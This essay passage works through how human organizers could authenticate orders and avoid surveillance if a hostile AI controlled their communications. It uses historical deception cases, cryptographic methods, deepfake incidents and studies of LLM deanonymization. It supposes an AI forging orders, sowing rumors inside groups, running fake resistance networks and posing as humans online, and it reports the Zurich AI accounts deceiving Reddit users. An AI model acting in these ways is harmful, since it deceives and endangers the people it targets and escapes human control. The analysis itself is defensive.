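The officers had some excuse for forgiving a missing check, because weak signals garbled many messages and frightened operators forgot things. But the excuse became weaker with each message that lacked the check. If a free operator forgets his check one time in five, a single omission means little, but he would forget it ten times in a row only about once in ten million (0.2^10). The officers seem to have excused each message separately. In an article on the affair, Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would diagnose "tunnel vision", and he notes that other sections of SOE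 also missed signs that the Germans were operating their radios. Rivalry with MI6, Britain's older intelligence service, probably made the failure harder to admit.

Giskes ended the game himself between April 1 and 4, 1944, by sending London a mocking message over three of the radio links. He complained that London was trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help.

A hostile AI could avoid some of Giskes's mistakes. It could imitate an operator's usual errors, which would remove Marks's best clue, and it could keep up thousands of false correspondences at once. But the missing check would still have exposed an AI if London had had a firm rule to stop sending agents when a check was missing.

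### Proving who sent an order

SOE's checks were a crude form of authentication, which means confirming who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The simplest method uses a pre-shared secret, such as a code word the strike committees in Alton and Barrow agree on in person. On a line the AI can hear, the word works only once, because the AI will then know it too.

A printed list of one-time replies gets around this. Suppose Alton and Barrow hold identical lists of a hundred numbered replies, each a random four-digit number. When Barrow receives an order in Alton's name, the exchange goes as follows:

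1. Barrow picks an unused line and asks for its reply, for example number 37.
2. Alton finds line 37 and answers 4817.
3. Barrow compares this with its own list, and both towns cross the line out.

A forger without the list has one chance in 10,000 of guessing each reply. If Barrow hangs up after three wrong answers, the forger's chance is about 3 in 10,000. But an AI could make one guess at each of 10,000 committees, which would give it a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of fooling at least one. Six-digit replies would reduce that to about 1 percent.

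Once the AI has a copy of the list, it can answer every remaining challenge correctly. A hacked phone lying next to the list might be able to photograph it, and neither town would notice anything missing. A prisoner can also give away somebody else's secret. According to Joseph Schreieder, the German police officer who worked with Giskes, a captured operator disclosed the code and security check of another agent, Aart Alblas. The Germans then monitored Alblas and eventually arrested him.

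The towns could add a duress signal, such as raising the last digit of the reply by one, to show that the sender is a prisoner. This works only if the captors don't know about the signal and the other town acts on it.

Even a secret list of replies confirms only who sent an order, not whether the AI changed it on the way. Suppose Alton writes "strike on Monday" and the AI changes it to Wednesday. Barrow asks for reply 37, the AI passes the question to Alton, and Alton answers truthfully. Because the reply is correct, Barrow accepts the order and plans to strike on Wednesday.

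The proof therefore has to depend on the order itself. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a way to do this in 1981, and a simple version needs only pencil and paper. The towns number their possible orders in a codebook, so that 12 means "strike on Monday" and 15 means "call off the strike". For each message they also share two secret numbers, a and b, chosen at random from 0 to 10,006. To send order m, Alton calculates a tag:

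tag = (a × m + b) mod 10,007

Here "mod 10,007" means the remainder after dividing by 10,007, a prime number. If a is 1,234 and b is 5,678, then order 12 gives 1,234 × 12 + 5,678 = 20,486, and the tag is the remainder, 472. Barrow does the same calculation and accepts the order if the tags match.

An AI that sees order 12 with tag 472 still can't work out the tag for order 15. Every possible value of a fits what it has seen, each with a different b, and each gives a different tag for order 15. The AI's chance of forging that order is therefore 1 in 10,007, however much computing power it has. But the towns must never use the same pair of secrets twice. If they reused this pair for order 15, the tag would be 4,174, which is 3,702 more than 472. The order numbers differ by 3, so an AI that saw both tags could divide 3,702 by 3 and find that a is 1,234.

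Barrow can't use these tags to prove to Calder that Alton sent an order, because Barrow knows the same secrets and could have made the tag itself. Each pair of towns also needs its own list of secrets, so 20 towns need 190 lists.

Digital signatures solve both problems. Alton creates two linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that only checks them. Its computer reduces the order to a short number, called a hash, which changes if anybody alters the text. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Any town can check the signature with Alton's public key, so 20 towns need only 20 pairs of keys.

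However, signing requires a computer. If the AI hijacks the phone that holds Alton's private key, as WeWorm hijacked WeChat accounts, it can sign any order as Alton. Alton would do better to keep the key on an old laptop that never goes online, and to copy each signature out by hand or print it as a barcode.

### The need for earlier trust

All these methods require the towns to have exchanged something safely beforehand. The cryptographer Colin Boyd proved in 1993 that two parties can't create a secure channel unless they already have one in some form. In the mid-1990s Ueli Maurer and Pierre Schmid developed a calculus for tracking who has exclusive access to each end of a channel. In their system, cryptography can carry security from an earlier channel to a later one, but can't create it from nothing.

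Suppose nobody in Barrow has ever met anyone from Alton, and Barrow knows nothing about Alton that the AI doesn't also know. The AI can then do anything Alton does to identify itself, including making its own keys, answering the same questions and following every step of the procedure. Barrow would see the same kind of messages either way, so no rule could make it accept the real Alton and reject the AI.

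The earlier channel doesn't have to be secret. To use signatures, Barrow only needs to be sure that a public key belongs to Alton. Somebody from Alton could go to a market and hand out leaflets printed with a short fingerprint of the key, since it does no harm if the AI reads them.

Old friends who test each other with shared memories have to ask about things that neither of them ever wrote down or said near a phone. An AI that had read years of their emails would know about a wedding, a broken leg or a dog's name.

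People can also vouch for one another. If Alton knows both Barrow and Calder, it can give each the other's key. But each introduction adds a chance of a mistake. If each is reliable 95 percent of the time, a chain of five is reliable only 77 percent of the time.

A prank on OpenAI shows how an impostor can go undetected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Staff Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (2026) recounts how two Russian comedians known as Vovan and Lexus posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. They talked to three members of OpenAI's national security staff for 17 minutes about arming Ukraine. The pranksters apparently kept their camera off throughout. Two of the staff said they had met Umerov before and were glad to speak to him again.

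According to 凤凰网's *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026), the comedians reached OpenAI by first fooling a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the meeting and sent them a briefing paper for it. The invitation seemed genuine because the official was. Nobody involved seems to have asked the supposed Umerov for anything that only the real one would know.

### A traitor among the committees

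Authentication can't reveal that a genuine sender is working for the AI. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the paper's scenario, several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some are traitors, who may tell different generals different things. The loyal generals must all do the same thing, and they must obey the order if the general who gave it is loyal.

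In the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals who exchange unsigned messages can be sure of agreeing on an order only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Three generals therefore can't tolerate a single traitor, but four can.

To see why three towns aren't enough, suppose Alton gives the orders. Alton tells Barrow to strike, but Calder claims that Alton told it to stay at work. Barrow can't tell whether Calder is lying or Alton gave the two towns different orders. If Calder is lying, Barrow has to obey Alton, so to be safe it must always follow the order Alton gave it. By the same reasoning, so must Calder. If Alton is the traitor, Barrow then strikes alone while Calder stays at work.

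Adding a fourth town, Denby, solves the problem. Alton sends its order to the other three, those three tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If Calder lies, Barrow still gets the true order from Alton and Denby, and Denby gets it from Alton and Barrow. If Alton is the traitor, the other three honestly exchange what they heard, end up with the same three reports and make the same choice. This takes nine messages. Handling two traitors the same way takes seven towns and 156 messages.

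The proof assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient notices if one is missing. An AI that controls the phones can violate all three assumptions. Couriers known to both towns come much closer to satisfying them.

Signatures prevent a traitor from misreporting somebody else's order. If Alton sends Barrow a signed order to strike and Calder a signed order to stay at work, the two towns can compare the orders and see that Alton has betrayed them. They then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as staying at work. With signatures, the loyal towns can agree even if one of the three is a traitor, and the same is true in larger groups with any number of traitors.

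But this only works if messages arrive by a known deadline. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that when nobody knows how long delivery might take, more than two-thirds of participants must be loyal, even if everyone signs their messages. An AI that can delay messages therefore removes much of the benefit of signatures. For the same reason, Culnane and Schneider's voting system needed signatures from more than two-thirds of its participants.

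### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA, one of the oldest and most common kinds of digital signature, depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who factored the number in Alton's public key could sign orders as Alton.

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for factoring RSA numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in September. On September 3, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's AI agent Devin, and on September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organizations with data centers full of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

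Longer keys are much harder to break. By the usual formula for the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. An AI that controlled some large data centers might factor a 1024-bit number, but no realistic number of stolen processors would be enough to factor a 2048-bit one. A group that uses RSA should therefore retire any 1024-bit keys, which some old equipment still has, and use at least 2048 bits.

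The formula assumes that nobody finds a much better method, but the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 suggest that AI might find one. Many messaging apps also use signatures that don't depend on factoring, so the September records aren't evidence for or against their security. The pencil-and-paper tags would remain secure after any such discovery, because their security doesn't depend on a calculation being hard.

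### Forged orders since 2022

The best-known forged order is a video in which Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. Hackers published it on Ukrainian websites on March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), hackers also put similar messages into a television channel's news ticker that day. The video was so crude that it fooled nobody, according to Hetzner and Kahn (2022). The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky soon answered with a video of his own. He could do so only because he still had working channels, which a hostile AI might have blocked.

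A more ambitious forgery aired on June 5, 2023, when several radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast an address in a voice like Vladimir Putin's. The speaker announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law and a general mobilization, and told people in the border regions to evacuate. The Kremlin said that hackers had broken into the broadcasts. The forgers combined an imitated voice with a channel that people already trusted.

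An attacker may not need to imitate a trusted channel if it can break into the real one. *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies* (Gerut, 2026) describes how Iranians received notifications from BadeSaba, a prayer app with more than 5 million downloads, as American and Israeli strikes hit Tehran on February 28, 2026. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik writes that the messages arrived over half an hour, first announcing that help had come and then calling on soldiers to lay down their weapons in return for amnesty. He thinks the hackers broke into the app's systems weeks or months earlier. In dev.ua's *‘Time for reckoning’*, the security expert Hamid Kashfi calls the choice of app smart, because its users tend to be religious and pro-government. But Iranian soldiers did not lay down their weapons en masse.

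Other recent fakes have aimed at loyalty more than obedience. Asianet Newsable describes a deepfake in which India's army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, announced a nonexistent government order to remove half of a group of Hindu soldiers from the army by 2028. Telangana Today's *Govt debunks deepfake video of Army Chief, warns of Pakistani disinformation campaign* (2026) reports that another deepfake of Dwivedi circulated in March 2026, alongside invented claims about official orders. In August, deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The view count doesn't show that anyone believed the videos or stopped fighting.

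Private calls have done more measurable damage. A fake prime minister of Singapore appeared on a Zoom call and helped to cheat a man out of US$3.8 million, according to Beltran (2026) in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*. In October 2026, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reported that Mexican authorities had arrested a former state treasurer, accusing him of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and presidential staff. A private call is dangerous because nobody else is listening who could object. A forged order sent to one committee would have the same advantage over a forged broadcast, which the real leaders could publicly deny.

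Reports from the field to headquarters can also be forged. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that Russian units were using AI-made videos to claim towns they hadn't captured. A month later, the Russian command reportedly dismissed a regimental commander over such videos, according to the same outlet's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). Leaders who believe a false report may issue a disastrous order that is genuine and correctly signed. Giskes exploited this by sending London news of sabotage that had never happened.

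### How well people recognize fakes

An experiment suggests that listening closely to a voice is a poor substitute for a code word. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 people, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, but they rarely confused two real people with similar voices.

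*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger online listening game, with 1,768 people and 138 voice systems. For video, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) describes a test in which 87 people watched 18 real clips and 18 AI-made ones, all without sound. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI voices reading the same scam-call scripts, but with only 22 listeners and 16 clips, its result is much less certain. Random guessing would average 50 percent in each of these tests.

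| Study | Participants judging real or fake | Fakes recognized | Genuine recordings recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong, voices | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, silent video | 87 | 43% when AI made the clip from text alone, 79% when it animated a photo | 64% |
| Bhatti and colleagues, scam calls | 22 | 37.5% of all clips, real and fake together | (included at left) |

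The averages probably overstate how well people would detect a capable AI's forgeries, because the tests include old and weak voice systems. Müller and Choong's listeners caught only 61 percent of the clips from commercial services. Practice raised accuracy slightly, from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen. An automatic detector got 94.5 percent right overall, but about 84 percent on clips from one of the newer kinds of system. A hostile AI could also test its forgeries against a detector before sending them, or take over the phone running the detector.

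But nearly all the voices in these studies belonged to strangers. A colleague of twenty years might notice an odd phrase, or that the speaker had forgotten an old grudge, when a stranger could not. The OpenAI staff who had met Umerov did not notice that they were talking to someone else, though they had met him only a few times.

### Genuine orders that nobody believes

In Müller and Choong's most worrying result, players recognized only 64.1 percent of genuine recordings, down from 72.7 percent in a similar game in 2021. They caught fakes about as well as the 2021 players did. The two games used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. Players also knew that about half the clips were fake, which would make people suspicious.

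When most messages are genuine, suspicious people can reject more real messages than forged ones. Suppose a committee receives 1,000 voice messages, 100 of them forged, and judges them as well as those listeners did. It would catch 71 of the forgeries and miss 29, but it would also reject 323 of the 900 genuine messages. More than four-fifths of the messages it rejected would therefore be genuine. An AI could make this worse by sending many clumsy forgeries, even if nobody believed them.

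In 1943, two agents captured in the Englandspiel, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, escaped from prison and reached Switzerland, where they reported that the Germans controlled the network. Giskes had expected this and sent London a message in another agent's name saying that the two men now worked for Germany. When the men arrived in England, the British believed the forged message and locked them up until after the Normandy landings.

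The distrust continued after the deception ended. British airborne troops who landed at Arnhem in September 1944 had orders not to cooperate with the Dutch resistance, although it could have given them information and communications they badly needed.

Leaders can also exploit doubt about recordings by calling a genuine one fake, a tactic that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". A committee that is afraid to strike could likewise dismiss a genuine order as forged. Authentication removes this excuse as well as real doubt, so it is worth using even for orders that sound convincing.

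### Standing instructions

If every live order is suspect, a movement could try to do without them by handing out standing instructions in person before a crisis, which would leave the AI no orders to forge. Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are kept in safes on the submarines, where hackers can't alter them.

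The Swedish government's booklet on war and crises tells the whole population to treat any announcement that resistance has ended as false. This rule is probably the simplest defense against a forged surrender, because someone who follows it can ignore a video of the prime minister surrendering without deciding whether it is a deepfake.

But it also blocks a genuine order to stop. In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders never to surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy forgeries, and when his brother called to him over a loudspeaker, he decided the voice was an imitator's. He and his companions kept fighting after the war ended and killed a number of islanders. Onoda gave up in March 1974, after his former commander flew to the island and relieved him of duty in person.

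The three towns would face a smaller version of the same problem if their strike turned out to be a trap. People would walk into it if the towns ignored every cancellation, but the AI could stop the strike with one phone call if they obeyed them all. Their standing rule therefore still needs the courier's code word to show that a cancellation is genuine.

Standing instructions therefore reduce but do not eliminate the orders that need checking. A reasonable compromise is to write down what each committee should do if it hears nothing, and to save the one-time replies for the few orders that would change those instructions. The list of replies then lasts longer, and the AI has fewer chances to interfere.

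### Better tests

The mathematics of authentication is well understood. Much less is known about whether ordinary people would follow the procedures for months under pressure, and SOE's trained staff failed to do so.

An experiment could test whether printed lists of replies help people tell genuine orders from forged ones. Researchers could ask twenty volunteer groups to coordinate a harmless task, such as choosing a meeting place each week, while an AI with access to their phones and recordings of their voices tried to mislead them. Half the groups would have the lists and half would rely on judgment. The researchers should count the genuine messages each group rejected as well as the forgeries it accepted. It would be especially useful to have some real senders leave out a check partway through and see how many groups stopped.

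Listening studies should also use the voices of the listeners' own friends, spouses and colleagues, in live calls where the listener can ask questions. If close colleagues caught nearly every clone, small groups could manage with fewer codes than these results suggest. If they did no better than strangers, a group that lost its safe channels before exchanging secrets would have to meet in person to exchange them.

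## Keeping an organization hidden from surveillance

An AI can't forge a secret that two people exchange face to face, but it may notice that they met, and then it can watch both of them. Twentieth-century secret police also had to find organizers who avoided the mail and the telephone. They often succeeded, though they never had enough people to do it thoroughly.

### How the Stasi watched East Germany

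East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers in the late 1980s, according to BStU, the agency that looked after its files. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, gives the ratio as one informer for every 89 citizens. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) describes the study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that raised the estimate of informers from 174,000 to 189,000.

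The Stasi aimed its informers at factories, churches and opposition circles, so dissidents ran a much higher risk of having one in their group than if it had scattered them at random. With random placement, a group of ten people would have had an 11 percent chance of including at least one informer (1 − (88/89)^10), and a group of thirty a 29 percent chance.

Stasi officers in postal uniforms filtered all the letters passing through East Germany's 15 regional sorting offices, working in hidden rooms, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Arno Polzin writes in Daniela Münkel's collection *Staatssicherheit* (2015) that they looked for particular addresses, handwriting and envelope features. Machines steamed the chosen letters open and glued them shut again, and the officers tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. According to an internal Stasi thesis, each reader read about 800 letters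 a day. That allows 36 seconds per letter in an eight-hour shift, and Polzin doubts that anyone could have kept it up.

The Stasi had the same difficulty with telephones. The department that tapped domestic calls had just over 1,000 staff in 1989. Its equipment could have monitored at most 4,000 calls at once, but Polzin writes that the department had nowhere near enough people to analyze them.

The Stasi also needed informers because people who fear punishment hide what they think. In June 1953 a strike by Berlin building workers grew into a national uprising within three days, and the Stasi had given the government no warning. It then searched for the organizers and repeatedly had to admit it couldn't find them. Over the following decades it expanded its network of informers, partly to prevent another surprise.

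### Breaking groups from within

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Stasi often used *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", against the opposition groups it found, because arrests would have damaged East Germany's reputation abroad. A 1976 directive set out the method. The Stasi-Mediathek describes how officers ruined a person's reputation by mixing true, damaging facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They arranged failures at work to destroy people's confidence, and they encouraged envy and mutual suspicion within groups. The approved methods also included anonymous letters and photographs of staged meetings.

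This took a lot of work because officers had to study each target, write a detailed plan and get a senior officer's approval. For organizations and prominent people, the minister or his deputy had to approve the plan. An AI that had read a group's messages could write a different set of rumors for each member in minutes and adjust them as people reacted. It also wouldn't need police, so the method would suit an AI trying to stay hidden.

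Even so, the Stasi didn't eliminate the opposition. In *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (German History in Documents and Images, 1989), dated June 1, the ministry counted about 160 opposition groups that still existed a few months before the mass demonstrations in Leipzig. The regime's concern for its reputation had protected them to some extent, but an AI might not care about its reputation.

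### Registered typewriters

From April 28, 1983, Romania required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police in an effort to stop anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe* (1983), an émigré magazine bitterly hostile to the regime, adds that the police "fingerprinted" each machine and confiscated the typewriters of people they considered enemies.

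The fingerprint was a sample of typing. Worn or crooked letters make each typewriter slightly different, so an examiner can compare a leaflet with the samples on file. If a country had a million registered machines and each comparison took five minutes, an examiner would need about 40 years to check one leaflet against them all. Sorting the samples by typeface would make the search shorter but still slow. Software could compare scanned samples in minutes.

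An AI would still need the samples, and somebody would have to find the leaflet and scan it. A match would identify the machine rather than the typist. A group could avoid the problem by writing by hand or using an unregistered machine, though the Stasi searched for handwriting too.

### A false resistance

*The Trust* (Roth, 2025) describes how the Soviet secret police ran a resistance group, the Monarchist Association of Central Russia, to target exiles who had fled Russia after losing the civil war. The police either set up the group or took it over around the end of 1921; historians disagree about which. The group posed as a credit association and used business terms as code, calling itself the "Trust" and the communists "competitors".

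The Trust's envoy, Alexander Yakushev, was a genuine monarchist whom the police had forced to cooperate. From November 1922 he told exile leaders that a secret movement inside the Soviet government would soon overthrow the communists, and that attacks from abroad would only unite Russians behind the regime. The Trust carried the exiles' messages and led visitors across the border at crossing points that the police controlled.

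Yakushev won over the exiles' representative in Helsinki, who had doubted him, by getting the representative's brother out of Russia. The police could easily arrange such favors, so a group's help didn't prove that it was genuine.

In August 1924 a sister operation to the Trust lured the revolutionary Boris Savinkov back to Russia, where police arrested him almost as soon as he crossed the border. The British spy Sidney Reilly crossed in September 1925 and never returned. *The Trust* (Harris, 1985) credits the deception with neutralizing exile groups for about six years. It ended in April 1927, when one of its agents, Eduard Opperput, fled to Finland and exposed it. Even the exposure helped the Soviet police, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Emigre Anti-Putin Opposition Risks Becoming Victim of a New Trust Operation*, because exiles who had believed in the Trust lost the respect of the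 others.

Some people saw through the deception. An adviser to the exiled general Pyotr Wrangel thought Yakushev's story sounded too well rehearsed, and Wrangel never met the Trust's representatives. Harris writes that another general, Alexander Kutepov, always sent some of his agents into Russia without telling the Trust. This was a sensible precaution because it kept the Trust from knowing everything he was doing.

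The Trust may also have been less impressive than its legend, since many accounts draw on semi-fictional Soviet books. Roth cites the historian Richard Spence, who found a secret 1924 report about the difficulty of fighting opponents with too few resources and argues that the Trust never controlled the exiles. Roth thinks Spence goes too far, because the exiles did hold back while the Soviet government recovered from the war.

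An AI could run many such organizations online. If ten real groups were recruiting and the AI had created ninety false ones, a newcomer choosing at random would have a 90% chance of joining a false one. But the Trust convinced people partly because they could meet Yakushev, cross a border and talk to supposed members in Moscow. To stage meetings like these, an AI would need human actors, including some who didn't know whom they were working for.

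### The limits that AI removes

AI can do much of the reading, listening and comparing that the Stasi lacked the staff for. In 2025 the Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Israeli military intelligence was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations and storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. That September, Microsoft cut off the intelligence unit's access to some of its services. The reports show large-scale collection, but they don't establish how accurately the software picks out the calls that matter.

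The evidence on identifying anonymous writers is better. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost $1 to $4. At that price, running one for every adult in a country with 50 million adults would cost $50 million to $200 million, which many governments could afford.

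For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues split the work into four steps:

1. A language model extracts details such as a person's job, city and interests from their posts.
2. A program converts these details into numbers and finds the most similar profiles.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is, and makes no guess if its confidence is too low.

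Lermen and colleagues used this method to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its guesses were right, it found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 percent. Extrapolating far beyond the pool they tested, they estimate that with 100 million candidates, their method would still find about 27 percent if 90 percent of its guesses had to be right.

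People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, so the results probably overstate how easily an AI could find careful organizers. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and judged that it had identified nine, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

People who write less are harder to identify. In a test on film discussions, the method found 3 percent of the people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An anonymous leaflet that says "strike on Monday" reveals far less about its author than a weekly newsletter full of local complaints, which might identify the person who wrote it.

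Face recognition already works well under good conditions. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its cameras had scanned more than 3 million faces in a year and raised ten false alarms, though these figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, could work on people in masks, but it has been less reliable outside the laboratory. In a 2022 test on 4,000 people filmed in a supermarket, a leading method ranked the right person first in only about half of its searches, though newer methods do better.

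The threat of AI personas infiltrating communities is still largely a projection. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one operator could run thousands of personas with lasting identities and memories, which would win a community's trust and gradually change its opinions. Platforms usually detect false accounts because they behave too much alike, but AI personas could avoid this by varying their language and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional and note that a human-run Russian influence campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

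AI infiltration has already happened on a smaller scale. In late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor, and the forum's members didn't find out until the researchers told the moderators. This shows that AI can pass as human in brief exchanges with strangers. It would be much harder for an AI persona to keep a strike committee's trust for a year while always having an excuse not to meet.

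Automated analysis can also weed out false alarms in numbers that would have overwhelmed the Stasi. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are organizers, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 organizers and about 500,000 other people, so fewer than one suspect in a hundred would be an organizer. The AI could then run a second, equally good test on the suspects, leaving 4,050 organizers and about 5,000 others. A third would leave about 3,650 organizers and 50 others.

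An AI can use three tests to narrow a list of suspects only if the tests make different mistakes. If all three treat people who go out at three in the morning as suspicious, they will keep flagging the same night-shift nurses. The AI would do much more to relieve a shortage of analysts than a shortage of police, because it would still need people or robots to follow, question or arrest the remaining suspects.

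### Secrecy and efficiency

Organizers can limit the damage from surveillance by controlling who knows whom. But the fewer people each member knows, the longer messages take to reach everyone. Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers modeled this trade-off in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2009).

The model represents an organization as a set of points, with a line between any two members who communicate. Efficiency is one divided by the average number of steps between two members along the shortest route. Secrecy is the share of members expected to remain hidden after the enemy catches one person, assuming that this also exposes everyone the person communicates with. The score is efficiency multiplied by secrecy, so a network with no efficiency or no secrecy scores zero.

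The table applies these formulas to ten people. In the "equal risk" columns, the enemy is equally likely to catch any member. In the "unequal risk" columns, a member's chance of being the one caught is proportional to their number of contacts plus one.

| Network of ten people | Average steps | Still hidden, equal risk | Still hidden, unequal risk | Score, equal risk | Score, unequal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
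| Everyone knows everyone | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One coordinator knows the other nine, who don't know each other | 1.8 | 72% | 51% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Three cells of three, each with one member who knows the coordinator | 2.5 | 66% | 65% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No coordinator; each person knows three others, and everyone is within two steps | 1.7 | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If everyone faces equal risk, the network with a single coordinator scores best. But unequal risk is more realistic, because an AI with metadata could search for well-connected people, much as Healy identified Paul Revere by calculation. When risk is unequal, the network without a coordinator scores better. Lindelauf and colleagues similarly found that when a person's risk depends on their place in the network, the best structures look like linked cells.

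The separate cells get the lowest score of the last three networks because their messages travel farther, but the model stops after one capture. If every prisoner gave up all their contacts, the network without a coordinator would collapse completely within two rounds of arrests, while the cells could take up to four rounds. The longer distance also slows the police, which gives members time to flee or cut a link. Cells are therefore worth their inefficiency when the group expects arrests and doesn't need quick decisions.

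### How repeated contact adds up

Every contact between members of a network carries some risk of detection. Suppose an organizer has 30 contacts a month, and the AI has a 2 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance that it notices at least one is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent, in the first month. Over six months and 180 contacts, the chance rises to about 97 percent. If the organizer had only five contacts a month, the chance would take six months to reach 45 percent.

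This calculation assumes that the contacts are independent, meaning that the AI's failure to notice one doesn't change its chance of noticing the next. In reality they may depend on each other, which can help or harm the organizer. For example, if all the meetings take place in the same cellar and the only risk is that the AI has a microphone there, 180 meetings are hardly more dangerous than one.

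Repetition may also make each contact easier to notice. Two people who sit on the same bench once look like strangers, but doing so ten times suggests that they know each other. With one contact a day, if the risk of exposure starts at 2 percent per contact and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each time, the chance of exposure in the first month is about 65 percent. Saved recordings make this worse, since an AI that becomes suspicious in June can search them for meetings it missed in March.

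The most useful defense is therefore to need fewer contacts, which is another reason to rely on standing instructions. Lowering the risk of each contact also helps. If each contact carried a 0.2 percent risk of exposure, the organizer in the example would have about a 30 percent chance of being exposed within six months, even with 30 contacts a month.

### When going offline is a signal

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, avoided phones and the internet and sent his messages by courier. He evaded the United States for nearly ten years after the attacks of September 2001. But the CIA learned of one trusted courier, known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, and in 2010 tracked him to a large walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. American forces killed bin Laden there on May 2, 2011.

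Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan looked suspicious partly because it was worth perhaps $1 million but had no telephone or internet connection, and because the residents burned their trash instead of putting it out for collection. Millions of Pakistani homes had no internet connection at the time, and the lack of one stood out only because people who could afford such a house usually had it. Even then, the CIA had no proof that bin Laden was inside, and President Obama later described the odds as about even.

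Courier communication had worked for years, but each message depended on the same few people. An AI with everyone's phone records could make the same comparison that exposed the house, but across a whole population, by estimating how often each person normally uses a phone and looking for those who suddenly stop. Several phones going silent at once are more revealing than one, as in Schneier's search for phones that switch off before a meeting. If five friends each leave their phones at home on one evening in ten, chosen at random, all five will do so on the same evening only once in 100,000 evenings.

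The committees in Alton, Barrow and Calder would therefore do better to keep using their phones for ordinary life. They could meet at a swimming pool or a choir practice, where people put their phones away, and choose couriers who already travel between the towns for work. They could also ask many people who know nothing about the strike to spend regular evenings without a phone. The more people did this, the less the AI could learn from any one person's evening without a phone.

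This kind of cover is easiest to establish before it is needed. Someone who starts leaving their phone at home the week after an AI takes over the network is easier to spot than someone who has done so every Thursday for three years.

### Informers

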